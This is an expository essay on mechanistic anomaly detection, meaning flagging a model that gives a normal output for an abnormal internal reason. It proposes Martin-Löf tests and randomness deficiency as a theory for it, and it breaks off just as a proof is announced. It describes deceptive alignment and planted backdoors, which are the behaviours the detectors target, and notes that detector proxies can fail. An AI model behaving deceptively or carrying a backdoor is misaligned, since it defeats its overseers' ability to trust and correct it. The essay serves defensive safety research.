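# Algorithmic randomness tests as a theory of anomaly detection inside trained models

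## Flagging a model that gets the usual result in an unusual way

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a research problem in AI safety. Given a trained model and a set of trusted inputs on which it is known to behave well, the goal is to flag any later run in which the model produces an ordinary-looking output for a different internal reason. Researchers have no agreed definition of a "different reason". Algorithmic randomness theory, a branch of mathematics dating from the 1960s, might supply one, but whether it can is an open question. The theory defines exactly when a single object, such as one string of coin tosses, is atypical of a probability distribution, and its theorems limit how often a test may label an object atypical.

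### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI systems, introduced the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The example involves a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a machine-learning model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour.

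On the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because a diamond is there. The images follow a very specific pattern across millions of pixels, in which views from several angles agree and the object stays put from frame to frame. If the model contains something like a simulation of physics, then the simulated physics explains this pattern, because the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that barely changes.

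Suppose that, on a new input, the model predicts that a robber will remove the diamond between two frames of video and leave a fake. The predicted pictures look the same as before because the robber studied the diamond and made the fake to match it, so the old explanation that the atoms stayed where they were no longer applies. If a robber tampers with the cameras instead, a different part of the explanation fails, because light from the diamond no longer produces the image. ARC suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, we may as well say that nobody stole it.

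In ARC's general version, a function f runs the model and returns one property of the output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On the trusted data, f varies around some average. For a new input x, the task is to determine how much of the gap between f(x) and that average the usual reasons explain.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC with Paul Christiano, used a widget factory to explain how it differs from ordinary anomaly detection. The factory measures each widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the mean on two or more measurements. Xu wants to apply the same kind of check to a model's reasoning instead of its output. Checking for strange inputs would not do this, because a model can process a strange input in the usual way and an ordinary one in an unusual way.

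The main attraction is that the detector would not need to know what bad behaviour looks like. ARC has in mind deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal it has, and stops once good behaviour no longer serves that goal. Its outputs may look fine right up to the point where they matter. (Whether unusual reasons and bad reasons really go together is a dispute of its own.)

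### Detectors without a definition

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test a detector of this kind, mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a trigger. A backdoored image classifier might answer "airplane" because the picture contains an airplane, or because someone has put a small checkerboard pattern in it. The defender has the trained weights and a small trusted set, and knows nothing about the training.

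The method repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights and measures the loss, a measure of the model's error, after each change. If the loss on the new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs, the two presumably depend on the same internal mechanism. Otherwise, the method flags the input. On a standard collection of backdoor attacks, it scored an average of 0.93 on a measure of defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, while the next best method scored 0.83.

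This is good evidence that backdoors can be caught, but it doesn't improve the definition, because the method uses the trusted set as a proxy for "normal" and a correlation as a proxy for "same mechanism". Keenan and colleagues write that there is no principled way to determine whether an output came from normal or anomalous internal mechanisms. Proxies can also fail without warning. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on the internal features of language models with planted quirks and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

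ARC's 2022 proposal needs an "explanation" of the model's behaviour on trusted data, so that one can check whether the explanation still holds on a new input. ARC admitted at the time that it had no adequate notion of explanation. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account ARC published in 2026, one of its researchers wrote that nobody had turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that the work had largely been deprioritised. Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, from August 2026, is more hopeful about the wider programme but agrees that when a model fails, nobody can yet look at its activations and tell that something has gone wrong.

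### One run, or the whole model

An anomaly detector could flag either a single run or the model itself. To judge a run, it records the activations (the values of the model's internal units) as the model processes an input, and tests whether that record is atypical. To judge the model, it examines the weights, or the circuit they implement, without reference to any particular input.

ARC makes this distinction for backdoors. In attack detection, the defender sees the input that carries the trigger and only has to recognise it as an attack. In detecting backdoors in models "at rest", as ARC calls it, the defender has only the model and must work out whether it contains a backdoor. ARC expects attack detection to be far easier.

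The distinction between single runs and whole models also matters for any probabilistic definition, because something can be atypical only relative to a reference distribution, P, that defines what is normal. For single runs, a natural P is the distribution of activation records that trusted inputs produce. A network with fixed weights is typically deterministic, so all the randomness in this P comes from the choice of input, and the defender can sample from P by running the model on more trusted inputs. For a whole model, P would have to be a distribution over models, and the defender usually has only one model. Activation records and models can both be written as finite bit strings, which algorithmic randomness theory can handle.

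### Eighty-five heads

Given P, the obvious approach is to flag anything that has low probability under it. Many existing detectors do roughly this. They fit a bell-shaped distribution to the activations on trusted inputs and flag runs that fall far out in its tails.

In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin comes up heads 85 times in a row. *Randomness Tests* (Shen, 2020) uses the scene to show that an outcome's low probability is not enough reason to doubt that the coin is fair. A fair coin has a probability of 2^-85, or about 1 in 4 × 10^25, of producing 85 heads, but it has the same probability of producing any other specific sequence of 85 heads and tails. A detector that flags anything this improbable will therefore flag every possible outcome.

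Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, imagines a program that simulates tosses of a coin slightly biased towards 1. The most probable output is a string of all 1s, which would also make a programmer suspect a bug. So the most probable object under P can still be a clear anomaly.

A further problem is that activations are nearly continuous, so one has to use probability density instead of probability, and density depends on the scale of measurement. Theis gives the example of a quantity x that follows an exponential distribution. Values of x near zero have the highest density, but all values of e^-x have equal density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this kind of change of coordinates in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* to argue that even knowing the true density exactly is not enough to pick out anomalies reliably without further assumptions. Recording a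 neural network's activations on another scale can therefore change which runs look improbable, although nothing inside the network has changed.

### Who chooses the test?

The standard statistical answer to the coin puzzle is to judge a group of outcomes together, using a measurable feature such as the number of heads. The p-value of an outcome is the probability, under P, of a result at least as extreme on that feature. Eighty-five heads out of 85 has a p-value of 2^-85, because only one sequence is that extreme. Forty-five heads has a p-value of about one third, which is unremarkable. P-values also limit false alarms, because a detector that flags only outcomes with a p-value of at most 0.01 will flag at most 1% of normal cases.

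The problem is now the choice of feature. In Shen's example, Rosencrantz tosses the coin 85 times, writes down the patternless sequence that results, and then announces that his test was "does the sequence equal this one?" The p-value is again 2^-85. This is obviously cheating, and the usual remedy is to fix the test before looking at the data.

Requiring the test to be chosen in advance is too strict, though. If you buy a book of random digits and find only zeros, you have grounds for complaint even if you hadn't planned to check for that. Shen's other example is a book whose digits turn out to be the decimal expansion of 8.5π, which surely no customer has ever planned to test for. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (Ebtekar, Wang and Janzing, 2025) raises the same problem for real detectors. A test for extreme sensor readings will miss a fault that leaves every sensor stuck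 at the same ordinary idle value.

Someone monitoring a trained model for outputs produced for strange internal reasons can't list the features to look for in advance, because the goal is to catch reasons nobody has thought of.

Shen's solution starts from the ordinary correction for running many tests. If N tests each have probability at most ε of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most Nε, so when one of the N tests is failed, its false-alarm probability should be multiplied by N. N should be roughly the number of tests that are as simple to state as the failed one. There are about 2^n descriptions of n bits, so for a test that takes n bits to describe, the factor should be about 2^n.

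Suppose that "all heads" takes ten bits to write in some fixed language. The corrected figure for 85 heads is then about 2^10 × 2^-85 = 2^-75, which is still overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. Rosencrantz's jumble has no description much shorter than itself, so describing it takes about 85 bits. The corrected figure is then about 2^85 × 2^-85 = 1, which is no evidence against a fair coin. One can therefore choose the test after seeing the data, as long as one multiplies the probability by 2 for each bit needed to describe the test.

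### Counting the bits in a description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since a program only needs the instruction to print zeros and the number one million. A million tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the program has to list every toss. Shorter programs are too scarce to cover most sequences, and fewer than one string in a million can have a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. The conditional complexity, K(x given y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can also read y.

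The value of K(x) depends on the programming language, but moving from one suitable language to another changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever x is. That difference hardly matters for long strings, but it could matter a great deal for 85 coin tosses.

We will later need the programs to be prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 have this property. If each codeword of length L has weight 2^-L, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. The total weight of a prefix-free set never exceeds 1. The numbers 2^-K(x), summed over every string x, therefore also come to at most 1, so we can treat them almost as probabilities and compare them directly with P(x).

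### Scores that one can only approach

A quantity is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops and outputs its value. K(x) is not computable, but an algorithm can approximate it by running all possible programs side by side, a step at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x and stopped. This length is an upper limit on K(x). It never rises and eventually equals K(x), but in general no one can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (Turing's halting problem).

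If we instead consider how many bits we save by compressing x, the estimate starts low and rises. A quantity is semicomputable from below when we can approximate it with a computable rising sequence but have no general way to know how close the current value is.

If x has some regularity that marks it as atypical, the detector's search will find it given unlimited time, but a low score so far never proves that x is normal. By contrast, as Vitányi notes in *Randomness*, the tests that statisticians actually run can usually be completed in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the data.

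### The nearest existing work

Three bodies of work come close to joining the two fields. Ebtekar and colleagues come closest on the mathematics. They score an outlier by its randomness deficiency, which is how many fewer bits it takes to describe the outlier than expected under P, and they show how to divide a whole system's score among its mechanisms. These are causal mechanisms in the world, such as those of a production line or a set of sensors, and each produces one variable from its direct causes. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the phrase "mechanistic anomaly" for a case where something has replaced one of these mechanisms. "Mechanistic" refers there to the process that generates the data, not to the inside of a neural network. One can try treating a layer or a circuit as a mechanism in this sense, but Ebtekar and colleagues do not make that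 inference.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) makes a related conjecture. Roughly, if a circuit has an extremely unlikely property, a fast algorithm will accept the circuit when given a short hint about its structure, but almost no random circuit has a hint that would make the algorithm accept it. The algorithm takes a whole circuit as its input, and ARC names mechanistic anomaly detection as one intended use of the explanations it is seeking.

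In ARC's 2026 essay, the author also observes that any strange property of a model shows up as a lower Kolmogorov complexity, and guesses that certain types of compression are the best way to communicate a model's structure. The author calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. The remarks belong to the part of the agenda about estimating how often a model will misbehave. Mechanistic anomaly detection has its own short section, and ARC does not connect the two.

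As of December 2026, nobody appears to have directly proposed running Martin-Löf tests (the central tests of algorithmic randomness theory) on the internals of a trained model. In related work, Theis proposes randomness deficiency as an ideal measure of whether an image is realistic. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) uses a practical variant of that measure, with an ordinary compressor in place of the shortest program, to spot inputs unlike the training data. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017) starts from Martin-Löf's notion of randomness and searches for infections in human DNA and irregular heartbeats in ECG recordings. Bakhtiarifard (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, estimates the algorithmic complexity of a network's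 weights and finds that it falls as the network learns and rises when it overfits. The purpose there is to understand training and compress models, not to flag anomalies. None of the four tests whether the activations in a single run are atypical of the trusted runs.

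## Martin-Löf tests and the limit on how many objects each level may flag

Statisticians usually test data at a single level of significance, such as 5% or 1%. In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) used an infinite series of levels (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and limited how many objects a test may flag at each one. His definition covers every test that a computer can carry out within those limits. He also proved that a single test can combine all the others, with a calculable loss of sensitivity.

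### The definition for strings of n bits

For a fair coin, P gives every string of n bits the same probability, 2^-n. A Martin-Löf test assigns each string a whole-number score of 0 or more. The flagged set at level m consists of all strings with a score of m or more. A string with a score of 7 is therefore in the flagged sets at levels 1 to 7, and each flagged set contains the flagged sets at all higher levels.

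The scores must satisfy two conditions:

- For every n and m, at most 2^(n-m) of the 2^n strings of length n score m or more.
- Some program lists every string at every level that it reaches. The program may run forever and may produce the list in any order.

Level 1 may flag at most half of all strings of length n, level 2 at most a quarter, and level m at most a fraction 2^-m. If P is a computable distribution other than the uniform one, the strings of length n that score m or more must have a total probability of at most 2^-m. A network of fixed size usually produces activation records of the same length for inputs of the same size, so for such records the condition is that a normal run reaches level m with probability at most 2^-m.

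A program must list the strings flagged at each level, which makes the score semicomputable from below, so a string not yet listed at some level may still be added later. Martin-Löf thought this listing requirement was the weakest one could imagine.

Neither condition determines what should look suspicious. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011) explain in *Algorithmic Tests and Randomness with Respect to a Class of Measures* that whoever constructs a test may declare anything a regularity, as long as the test does not find too many regularities.

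### Ones in the odd positions

*Randomness* gives the example of a test for strings whose odd-numbered bits are all 1. The even-numbered bits can be anything, so half of such a string may be as irregular as coin tosses. The score is the number of odd-numbered bits that equal 1 before the first that equals 0.

The string 10100 scores 2, because its first and third bits are 1 and its fifth is 0. The string 11011 contains more ones but scores only 1, since its third bit is 0. The string 01111 scores 0 and 11111 scores 3.

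To check that this is a valid test, we have to count the strings that score at least m. A string does so exactly when bits 1, 3, 5 and so on up to bit 2m-1 are all 1. That fixes m bits and leaves the other n-m free, so exactly 2^(n-m) strings qualify, which is the most that the definition allows. If the string is too short to have a bit in position 2m-1, it cannot score m, and the count is zero. For strings of five bits, the figures are:

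| Level | Bits that must be 1 | Strings flagged | Most allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 1st and 3rd | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1st, 3rd and 5th | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th | 0 | 2 |

A score measures only the regularity that the test is designed to detect. If we write heads as 1, Rosencrantz's 85 heads score 43 on this test, because 43 of the 85 positions are odd. A test that counted the heads at the start of the string would score them 85.

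### Infinite sequences

*Randomness* points out that we can't define a typical infinite sequence of tosses as one that has every property that holds with probability 1, because no sequence does. One such property is that the proportion of heads tends to a half. Another is being different from a particular sequence. Any particular sequence has probability 0, so the property of differing from it has probability 1, but the sequence itself lacks that property. As in Rosencrantz's trick, the property is made to fit one outcome.

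Martin-Löf's solution was to consider only tests that a program can carry out. A program can read only finitely many tosses, so it must judge a sequence by its beginning. For each level m, the program lists finite strings and flags every infinite sequence that starts with one of them. The sequences flagged at level m must together have probability at most 2^-m. *Patterns and Probabilities* (Zaffora Blando, 2020) explains that, in statistical terms, we reject a whole sequence at a given level as soon as we would reject one of its initial segments at that level.

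A sequence fails a test if it reaches every level, and it is random in Martin-Löf's sense if it fails no test. A sequence with a 1 in every odd position reaches each level m after 2m-1 tosses, so it fails the odd-position test. If the first 0 in an odd position comes at toss 81, the sequence scores 40 and passes, although it may fail some other test.

The sequences that fail a given test have probability 0, since their probability is at most 2^-m for every m. There are infinitely many tests, but each comes from a program, and the programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A numbered series of sets that each have probability 0 together have probability 0, so a fair coin produces a random sequence with probability 1. Rosencrantz's trick no longer works because there are too few programs to provide a separate test for every infinite sequence.

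Finite strings can't be sharply divided into random and non-random. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that it would be senseless to call a string random and then call it non-random after changing its first bit. Activation records are finite, so we have only the score for them.

### Fewer flags and stronger evidence

A test must become stricter at each level to stay within its limit. In the odd-position test, each additional level requires one more 1, which halves the number of strings that qualify.

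Martin-Löf's example is a test that rejects a string if its number of ones is too far from half the string's length. The threshold at each level is as low as the limit permits. For a million coin tosses, counting heads as ones, the bell-curve approximation puts the threshold at about 340 heads above or below 500,000 for level 1, 2,450 for level 20 and 3,570 for level 40. A coin that comes up heads 50.2% of the time would typically produce about 502,000 heads, which is enough for level 13 but not for level 20. Requiring level 40 would make each flag much stronger evidence, but the test would almost never flag this coin.

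The same trade-off applies to monitoring a model. If a detector scores 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) normal runs, meaning runs whose activation records come from P, the expected number of false alarms at level m is at most 2^30 × 2^-m.

| Level | Greatest chance that a normal run reaches it | Expected false alarms in 2^30 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in a million | At most 1,024 |
| 30 | About 1 in a billion | At most 1 |
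| 40 | About 1 in a trillion | At most about 0.001 |

These limits hold even if the runs influence one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. At level 40, the chance of even one false alarm in the whole billion runs is also at most about 0.001. A team with the time to investigate a thousand alarms could use level 20, whereas a system that shuts the model down automatically might need level 40. (ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is much less strict, since its verifier may accept 1% of random circuits, which corresponds roughly to level 6.)

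The limit at each level is a fraction of the possible strings, so the number flagged can still be large. If the records have 100 bits, level 40 may flag up to 2^60 (about a billion billion) of the 2^100 possible records.

### Missed anomalies

The definition of a Martin-Löf test limits false alarms but does not require the test to detect any anomalies. For example, a test that gives every string a score of 0 is valid because it satisfies both conditions, even though it never flags anything.

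P alone can't be used to set a limit on misses, because it doesn't determine how often a test misses anomalies. Shen criticises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on testing random number generators on this point. The guidance treats the probability of accepting a bad generator as hard to calculate, but Shen replies that no such probability exists, because "the generator is bad" does not specify a distribution. He also objects to its advice that a sequence with a p-value of at least 0.001 is random with 99.9% confidence, since passing one test doesn't justify that confidence.

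How well the odd-position test works depends heavily on the type of anomaly. If a faulty source produces 100-bit strings with a 1 in every odd position and fair coin tosses in the even ones, every string scores 50, so the test catches the fault every time at level 40. If the source instead puts a 1 in every even position and tosses a fair coin for the odd ones, the scores have exactly the same distribution as for a fair coin, so the test is useless even though the fault is just as large.

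To calculate how many anomalies a detector would miss, we would need a second distribution that describes the anomalies. For mechanistic anomaly detection, this would be a distribution over the ways a model might produce an ordinary output for an unusual reason, and nobody has one. Without it, we can still combine as many tests as possible, so that an anomaly goes undetected only if every test misses it.

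### Pooling all the tests

Martin-Löf showed how to combine every possible test into one. The method has two steps, and the harder one is listing all the tests.

An algorithm can list all programs, since each is a finite string. But most programs do not produce a valid test, and no algorithm can decide in general which ones do. Filtering each program's output solves this problem. When the program assigns a string to a level, the filter adds the string only if every flagged set stays within its limit. Otherwise, it leaves the string out and ignores all of the program's later output.

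Whatever the program does, the filtered output is a valid test. If the program already produces a valid test, the filter leaves it unchanged. The filtered programs therefore form a complete list of tests, which we can number 0, 1, 2 and so on.

For a fair coin, the filter only has to count strings. For other distributions, it has to compare probabilities that a computer may only be able to approximate, so it may never be able to determine whether a total that looks equal to the limit is slightly above it. Bienvenu and colleagues handle this by letting the filter accept sets with up to twice the permitted probability, then lowering all the scores by a constant to compensate.

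Next, we pool the tests on the list into a single test. The pooled test flags a string at level m if, for some i, test i flags it at level m+i+1. We therefore check test 0 at level m+1, test 1 at level m+2, and so on. Without this shift, the pooled test could exceed the limit of 2^-m, because each test may already use up all of it.

The probability of the pooled set is at most the sum of the probabilities of the sets that go into it:

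2^-(m+1) + 2^-(m+2) + 2^-(m+3) + … = 2^-m × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2^-m.

If some of the sets overlap, the true probability is lower still. A program can also list the pooled sets by running all the filtered programs side by side, one step at a time. The pool therefore meets both conditions and is itself a Martin-Löf test.

If test number i gives a string a score of s, the pool gives it at least s-(i+1). The difference depends on which test we are comparing with the pool, but not on the string or its length. This makes the pool a universal test, which scores every object at least as high as any other test does, up to a constant. (No algorithm can compute its scores exactly.)

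### What pooling costs

Shifting each test by its place in the list is wasteful. The thousandth test must give a string a score above 1,000 to contribute to the pool. No test can give an n-bit string a score above n, so the thousandth test has no effect on strings of 1,000 bits or fewer.

A more efficient method is to give each test a prefix-free name and shift the test by the name's length in bits, L. Each test then adds at most 2^-(m+L) to the probability of the pooled set at level m. Since the weights 2^-L of prefix-free names never total more than 1, the tests together add at most 2^-m, and the proof works as before.

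A test that takes 10 bits to name must score 50 for the pool to score 40. That means the test needs a result with a probability of about one in a thousand trillion to keep the pool's chance of a false alarm below one in a trillion. A test with a 3-bit name needs to score only 43, and one with a 100-bit name needs to score 140.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* finds a similar reduction for a universal test that scores a string by its randomness deficiency, which is how far the string can be compressed. Each test on the list loses at most 2L+2 levels, where L is roughly the number of binary digits in that test's position. The thousandth test loses at most about 20 levels instead of 1,000.

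This is the same correction as in the 85-heads example, where each bit in a test's description doubled the probability. The ordinary correction for 1,024 tests also subtracts ten levels, because it divides a total false-alarm probability of 2^-40 equally, leaving 2^-50 for each test. With infinitely many tests, equal shares would all be zero, so tests with shorter descriptions get larger shares.

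The pool also helps with a problem in the ordinary correction, which grows with the number of tests, even when strangers declared them. Shen imagines a crowd watching a series of coin tosses, where each person has declared a test in advance. If the outcome fails one of the tests, the person who declared it may protest that she knew nothing about the others and that they shouldn't weaken her finding. Yet if a laboratory has a thousand researchers who all use a 5% threshold, we should expect dozens of papers reporting effects that do not exist. Shen thinks neither side has a fully convincing answer. In the pooled test, the correction depends only on the test's name, so it is the same however many people are watching, but someone has to assign the names.

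Correcting for the use of many tests often weakens the evidence only slightly. Shen suggests using ordinary file compressors as tests. If a compressor shortens a file by a dozen bytes, the probability that fair coin tosses would produce such a file is about 2^-96. Correcting for a thousand different compressors lowers the level by about ten, from 96 to 86.

### Universal and optimal tests

Some mathematicians use "universal" for a weaker property. *Universality, Optimality, and Randomness Deficiency* (Hölzl and Shafer, 2014) calls a test for infinite sequences universal if every sequence that fails any test also fails this one, and Zaffora Blando uses the word in the same way. The paper calls a test optimal if its scores are never more than a constant below those of any other test, where the constant may depend on the other test but not on the sequence. Martin-Löf used "universal" for this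 stronger property, which the pooled test has.

A test can be universal in the weaker sense without being optimal. One example keeps only the odd-numbered levels of an optimal test, from level 3 upwards. The old level 3 becomes level 1, the old level 5 becomes level 2, and the old level 39 becomes level 19. Any sequence that reached every level before still does, so the new test catches exactly the same sequences. But a sequence that scored 40 now scores 19, and one that scored 1,000 now scores 499. The gap between old and new scores has no upper limit, so the new test is not optimal.

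Hölzl and Shafer also construct a more extreme case, in which a universal test has one particular level with a persistent gap. For every level of the rival test, however strict, some sequence is flagged there but not at that level of the universal test.

The weaker property is useless by itself for anomaly detection because it concerns only objects that reach every level, which no finite activation record can do. We need the stronger property because it applies to finite scores such as 20 or 40.

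### When the constant matters

The scores that any two universal Martin-Löf tests give a string differ by at most a constant, which is the same for all strings. As with the choice of programming language for Kolmogorov complexity, the difference hardly matters for long strings with large scores, but it can matter enormously for short strings because the theory does not limit the size of the constant.

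For example, we can subtract 100 from every score of a universal test, replacing any negative result with 0. The new test is still universal, because we have only increased the constant. However, no string of 85 bits could score more than 85 on the original test, so every such string now scores 0, including the 85 heads.

We can also cheat to raise a sequence's score. After Rosencrantz writes down his patternless sequence of 85 tosses, he can construct a Martin-Löf test that gives it a score of 85 and everything else a score of 0. If he puts this test first in the list, where the shift is only one level, the pool gives his sequence a score of 84, and his pool is also universal. To prevent this, we have to fix the list of tests and their names before we see the data.

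Shen thinks that agreement up to a constant may be the best a mathematical theory can offer, but that it isn't enough for a practical standard, which would require people to agree on a specific language for describing tests. He expects this language to depend on the subject and take into account the relations and constants that arise naturally there. He knows of no serious attempt to create one.

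One of Shen's examples is the 2014 referendum in Sevastopol, Crimea, on annexation by Russia. The official results gave 306,258 registered voters, 274,101 ballots and 262,041 votes in favour. The number of ballots is the whole number nearest to exactly 89.5% of registered voters, and the number of votes in favour is the whole number nearest to exactly 95.6% of ballots. If all counts were equally likely, two such matches would occur about once in 84,000 referendums. But nobody had announced this test beforehand, so we have to correct for all the other coincidences that would have looked equally suspicious. Shen cites a rough estimate, which also uses other information about the vote, that the corrected probability is at most 0.1%. He expects most statisticians to agree that the coincidence is remarkable, but not to agree on a figure.

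A language for trained models might give short names to tests that look at a single layer or circuit, and longer names to tests that combine hundreds of scattered units. How much the choice of language matters would depend on the anomaly. An activation record of 10,000 16-bit numbers has 160,000 bits, so an anomaly that scored several thousand on some simple test would stand out in almost any reasonable language. An anomaly that scored only 50 would have a pooled score of 40 if the relevant test's name took 10 bits, but that test would contribute nothing if its name took 50 bits.

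## Randomness deficiency as a score for a single object

The pooled test needs a list of tests and a name for each one. Randomness deficiency needs neither, because it depends only on how briefly a program can describe the object itself. The deficiency of an object x is

-log P(x) - K(x given P),

where the logarithm is to base 2, so the result is in bits.

The first term is the length of x in bits under a code designed for P. Such a code assigns short codewords to probable objects and long ones to improbable objects, so an object with probability 2^-20 gets about 20 bits. The second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given a description of P. The deficiency is therefore the number of bits that this program saves compared with the code for P.

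The code for P uses 85 bits for every sequence of 85 fair coin tosses. The description "all heads" takes ten bits, so a sequence of 85 heads has a deficiency of 75, which matches the corrected probability of 2^-75 from earlier. Rosencrantz's jumbled sequence has a deficiency of about zero.

### The limit on false alarms

To limit false alarms, we work out the expected value of 2^deficiency for objects that come from P. Each object contributes its probability, P(x), multiplied by 2^-K(x given P) / P(x). P(x) cancels, which leaves

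sum over all x of 2^-K(x given P) ≤ 1.

This limit on the total weight of prefix-free programs is called the Kraft inequality. (With programs that are not prefix-free, the argument fails. There are 2^L strings of L bits, each with weight 2^-L, so every length could add 1 to the total.)

The expected value of 2^deficiency for a normal object is at most 1. If normal objects had a deficiency of m or more with probability above 2^-m, those objects alone would contribute more than 2^m × 2^-m = 1 to the expected value. A normal object therefore has a deficiency of m or more with probability at most 2^-m, the same limit as for level m of a Martin-Löf test.

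### A thousand units

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units and that, under P, each fires independently with probability 0.1. In one run, 200 of them fire.

Under P, each unit that fires takes log 10 = 3.32 bits to encode and each silent unit takes log(1/0.9) = 0.152 bits. The whole pattern takes 200 × 3.32 + 800 × 0.152 = 786 bits.

A shorter description gives the number of units that fired, then the position of this pattern in a list of all patterns with that number. The number is between 0 and 1,000, so it takes about 10 bits. There are about 2^717 patterns with exactly 200 active units, so the position takes about 717 bits. The total is about 727 bits, and the deficiency is at least about 786 - 727 = 59 bits. Vidakovic's *Adjusted Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Words with Empirical Entropy Normalization* (2025) uses the same two-part description to put an upper limit on K.

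We can also get this figure from the count alone. The probability that exactly 200 units fire is 2^717 × 2^-786 = 2^-69, and specifying the count takes 10 of those 69 bits, which leaves 59.

Strictly, we should also subtract the length of the instructions for reading the description, which depends on the programming language. But if we fix the two-part code in advance and use it in place of K, no unknown constant remains. The same calculation for other counts gives:

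| Units that fire | Bits in the code for P | Bits in the two-part description | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 10 | 142 |
| 50 | 310 | 292 | 18 |
| 100 | 469 | 474 | -5 |
| 200 | 786 | 727 | 59 |

The pattern in which no unit fires has the highest score in the table, even though it is the most probable of all 2^1000 patterns. The string of all 1s from Theis's biased coin is a similar case. Ebtekar and colleagues derive the general form of this example and point out that it puts unusually high and unusually low counts on the same scale.

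The 59 bits are a lower limit, because the pattern may have further regularities. If the 200 active units are the first 200 in the layer, a short program can list them and the deficiency is above 700 bits. But Vidakovic shows that few strings with a given number of ones compress much further, just as few coin-toss sequences compress much. All but about one in a million patterns with 200 active units have deficiencies below about 90 bits.

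Vidakovic also proposes a ratio that compares K with the length expected from the string's own proportion of ones. This ratio would miss the anomaly here, which is that the number of active units is atypical under P. The ratio measures only regularity beyond that number, so it would be close to 1 for most runs with 200 active units.

### Limiting an average instead of a probability

A Martin-Löf test is a p-test, which means that a normal object scores m or more with probability at most 2^-m. Randomness deficiency is an e-test, which meets the stricter condition that the expected value of 2^score is at most 1 for normal objects.

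*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) interprets such a test as a bet against P. A gambler stakes one dollar and gets back 2^score dollars. If the objects come from P, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, so turning one dollar into a trillion is strong evidence against P.

Bienvenu and colleagues describe a betting game that leads to randomness deficiency. In a version for finite strings, Alice produces a string and Bob tries to guess it. If he guesses x correctly, Alice pays him 1/P(x). When Alice draws her string from P, Bob's expected winnings are at most 1 whatever his strategy. If Bob guesses each string x with probability 2^-K(x given P), favouring simple strings, his expected winnings when Alice produces x are 2^-K(x given P) / P(x), which is exactly 2^deficiency. His expected winnings are therefore large when x is much simpler than P would lead one to expect.

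Every e-test is also a p-test, by the argument that gave us the false-alarm limit, but some p-tests are not e-tests. The odd-position test gives a score of s with probability 2^-(s+1), so each possible score adds 2^s × 2^-(s+1) = 1/2 to the expected value. For 85 tosses, the total is 22.5. As a bet, the test would pay out an average of $22.50 for every dollar staked, even with a fair coin.

To turn a p-test into an e-test, we have to reduce its scores. One standard formula, which Vovk and Wang credit to Aaditya Ramdas, reduces a score of 20 to 12.4, 40 to 30.4 and 1,000 to 981. More generally, Bienvenu and colleagues show that an object's best possible p-test score exceeds its best possible e-test score by at most about twice the logarithm of the e-test score, plus a constant. The reduction therefore matters for scores near the threshold and hardly at all for very large ones. An e-test score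 of 40 already counts as a p-test score of 40, so converting in the other direction doesn't require lowering the scores. Vovk and Wang prove that no rule can safely convert every e-test score into a higher p-test score.

E-tests give lower scores but are easier to combine. The average of several payouts is a valid payout no matter how the tests depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If 1,024 e-tests all give a run a score of 40, their average also gives it 40. If 1,024 p-tests all gave it 40, the ordinary correction for multiple tests would reduce the score to 30.

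When e-tests are independent, the gambler can stake the winnings from one on the next. The payouts multiply, so the scores add, and two scores of 20 make 40. Adding p-test scores would exaggerate the evidence. Two independent p-values of 2^-20 have a product of 2^-40, but the chance of a product that small is about 2^-35, so the combined score should be about 35. Because their scores add, e-tests are convenient for splitting a system's score among its mechanisms.

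They also suit a monitor that keeps collecting evidence and may stop at any time. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, write that the only admissible methods in that setting are based on e-values, meaning payouts from e-tests. (A method is admissible if no other valid method is at least as good in every case and better in some.)

### Why no other e-test does much better

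If P is computable, randomness deficiency dominates every e-test that is semicomputable from below. For any such test, there is a constant c such that every object's deficiency is at least its score on the test minus c. Ebtekar and colleagues state this as a theorem, and the proof has three steps.

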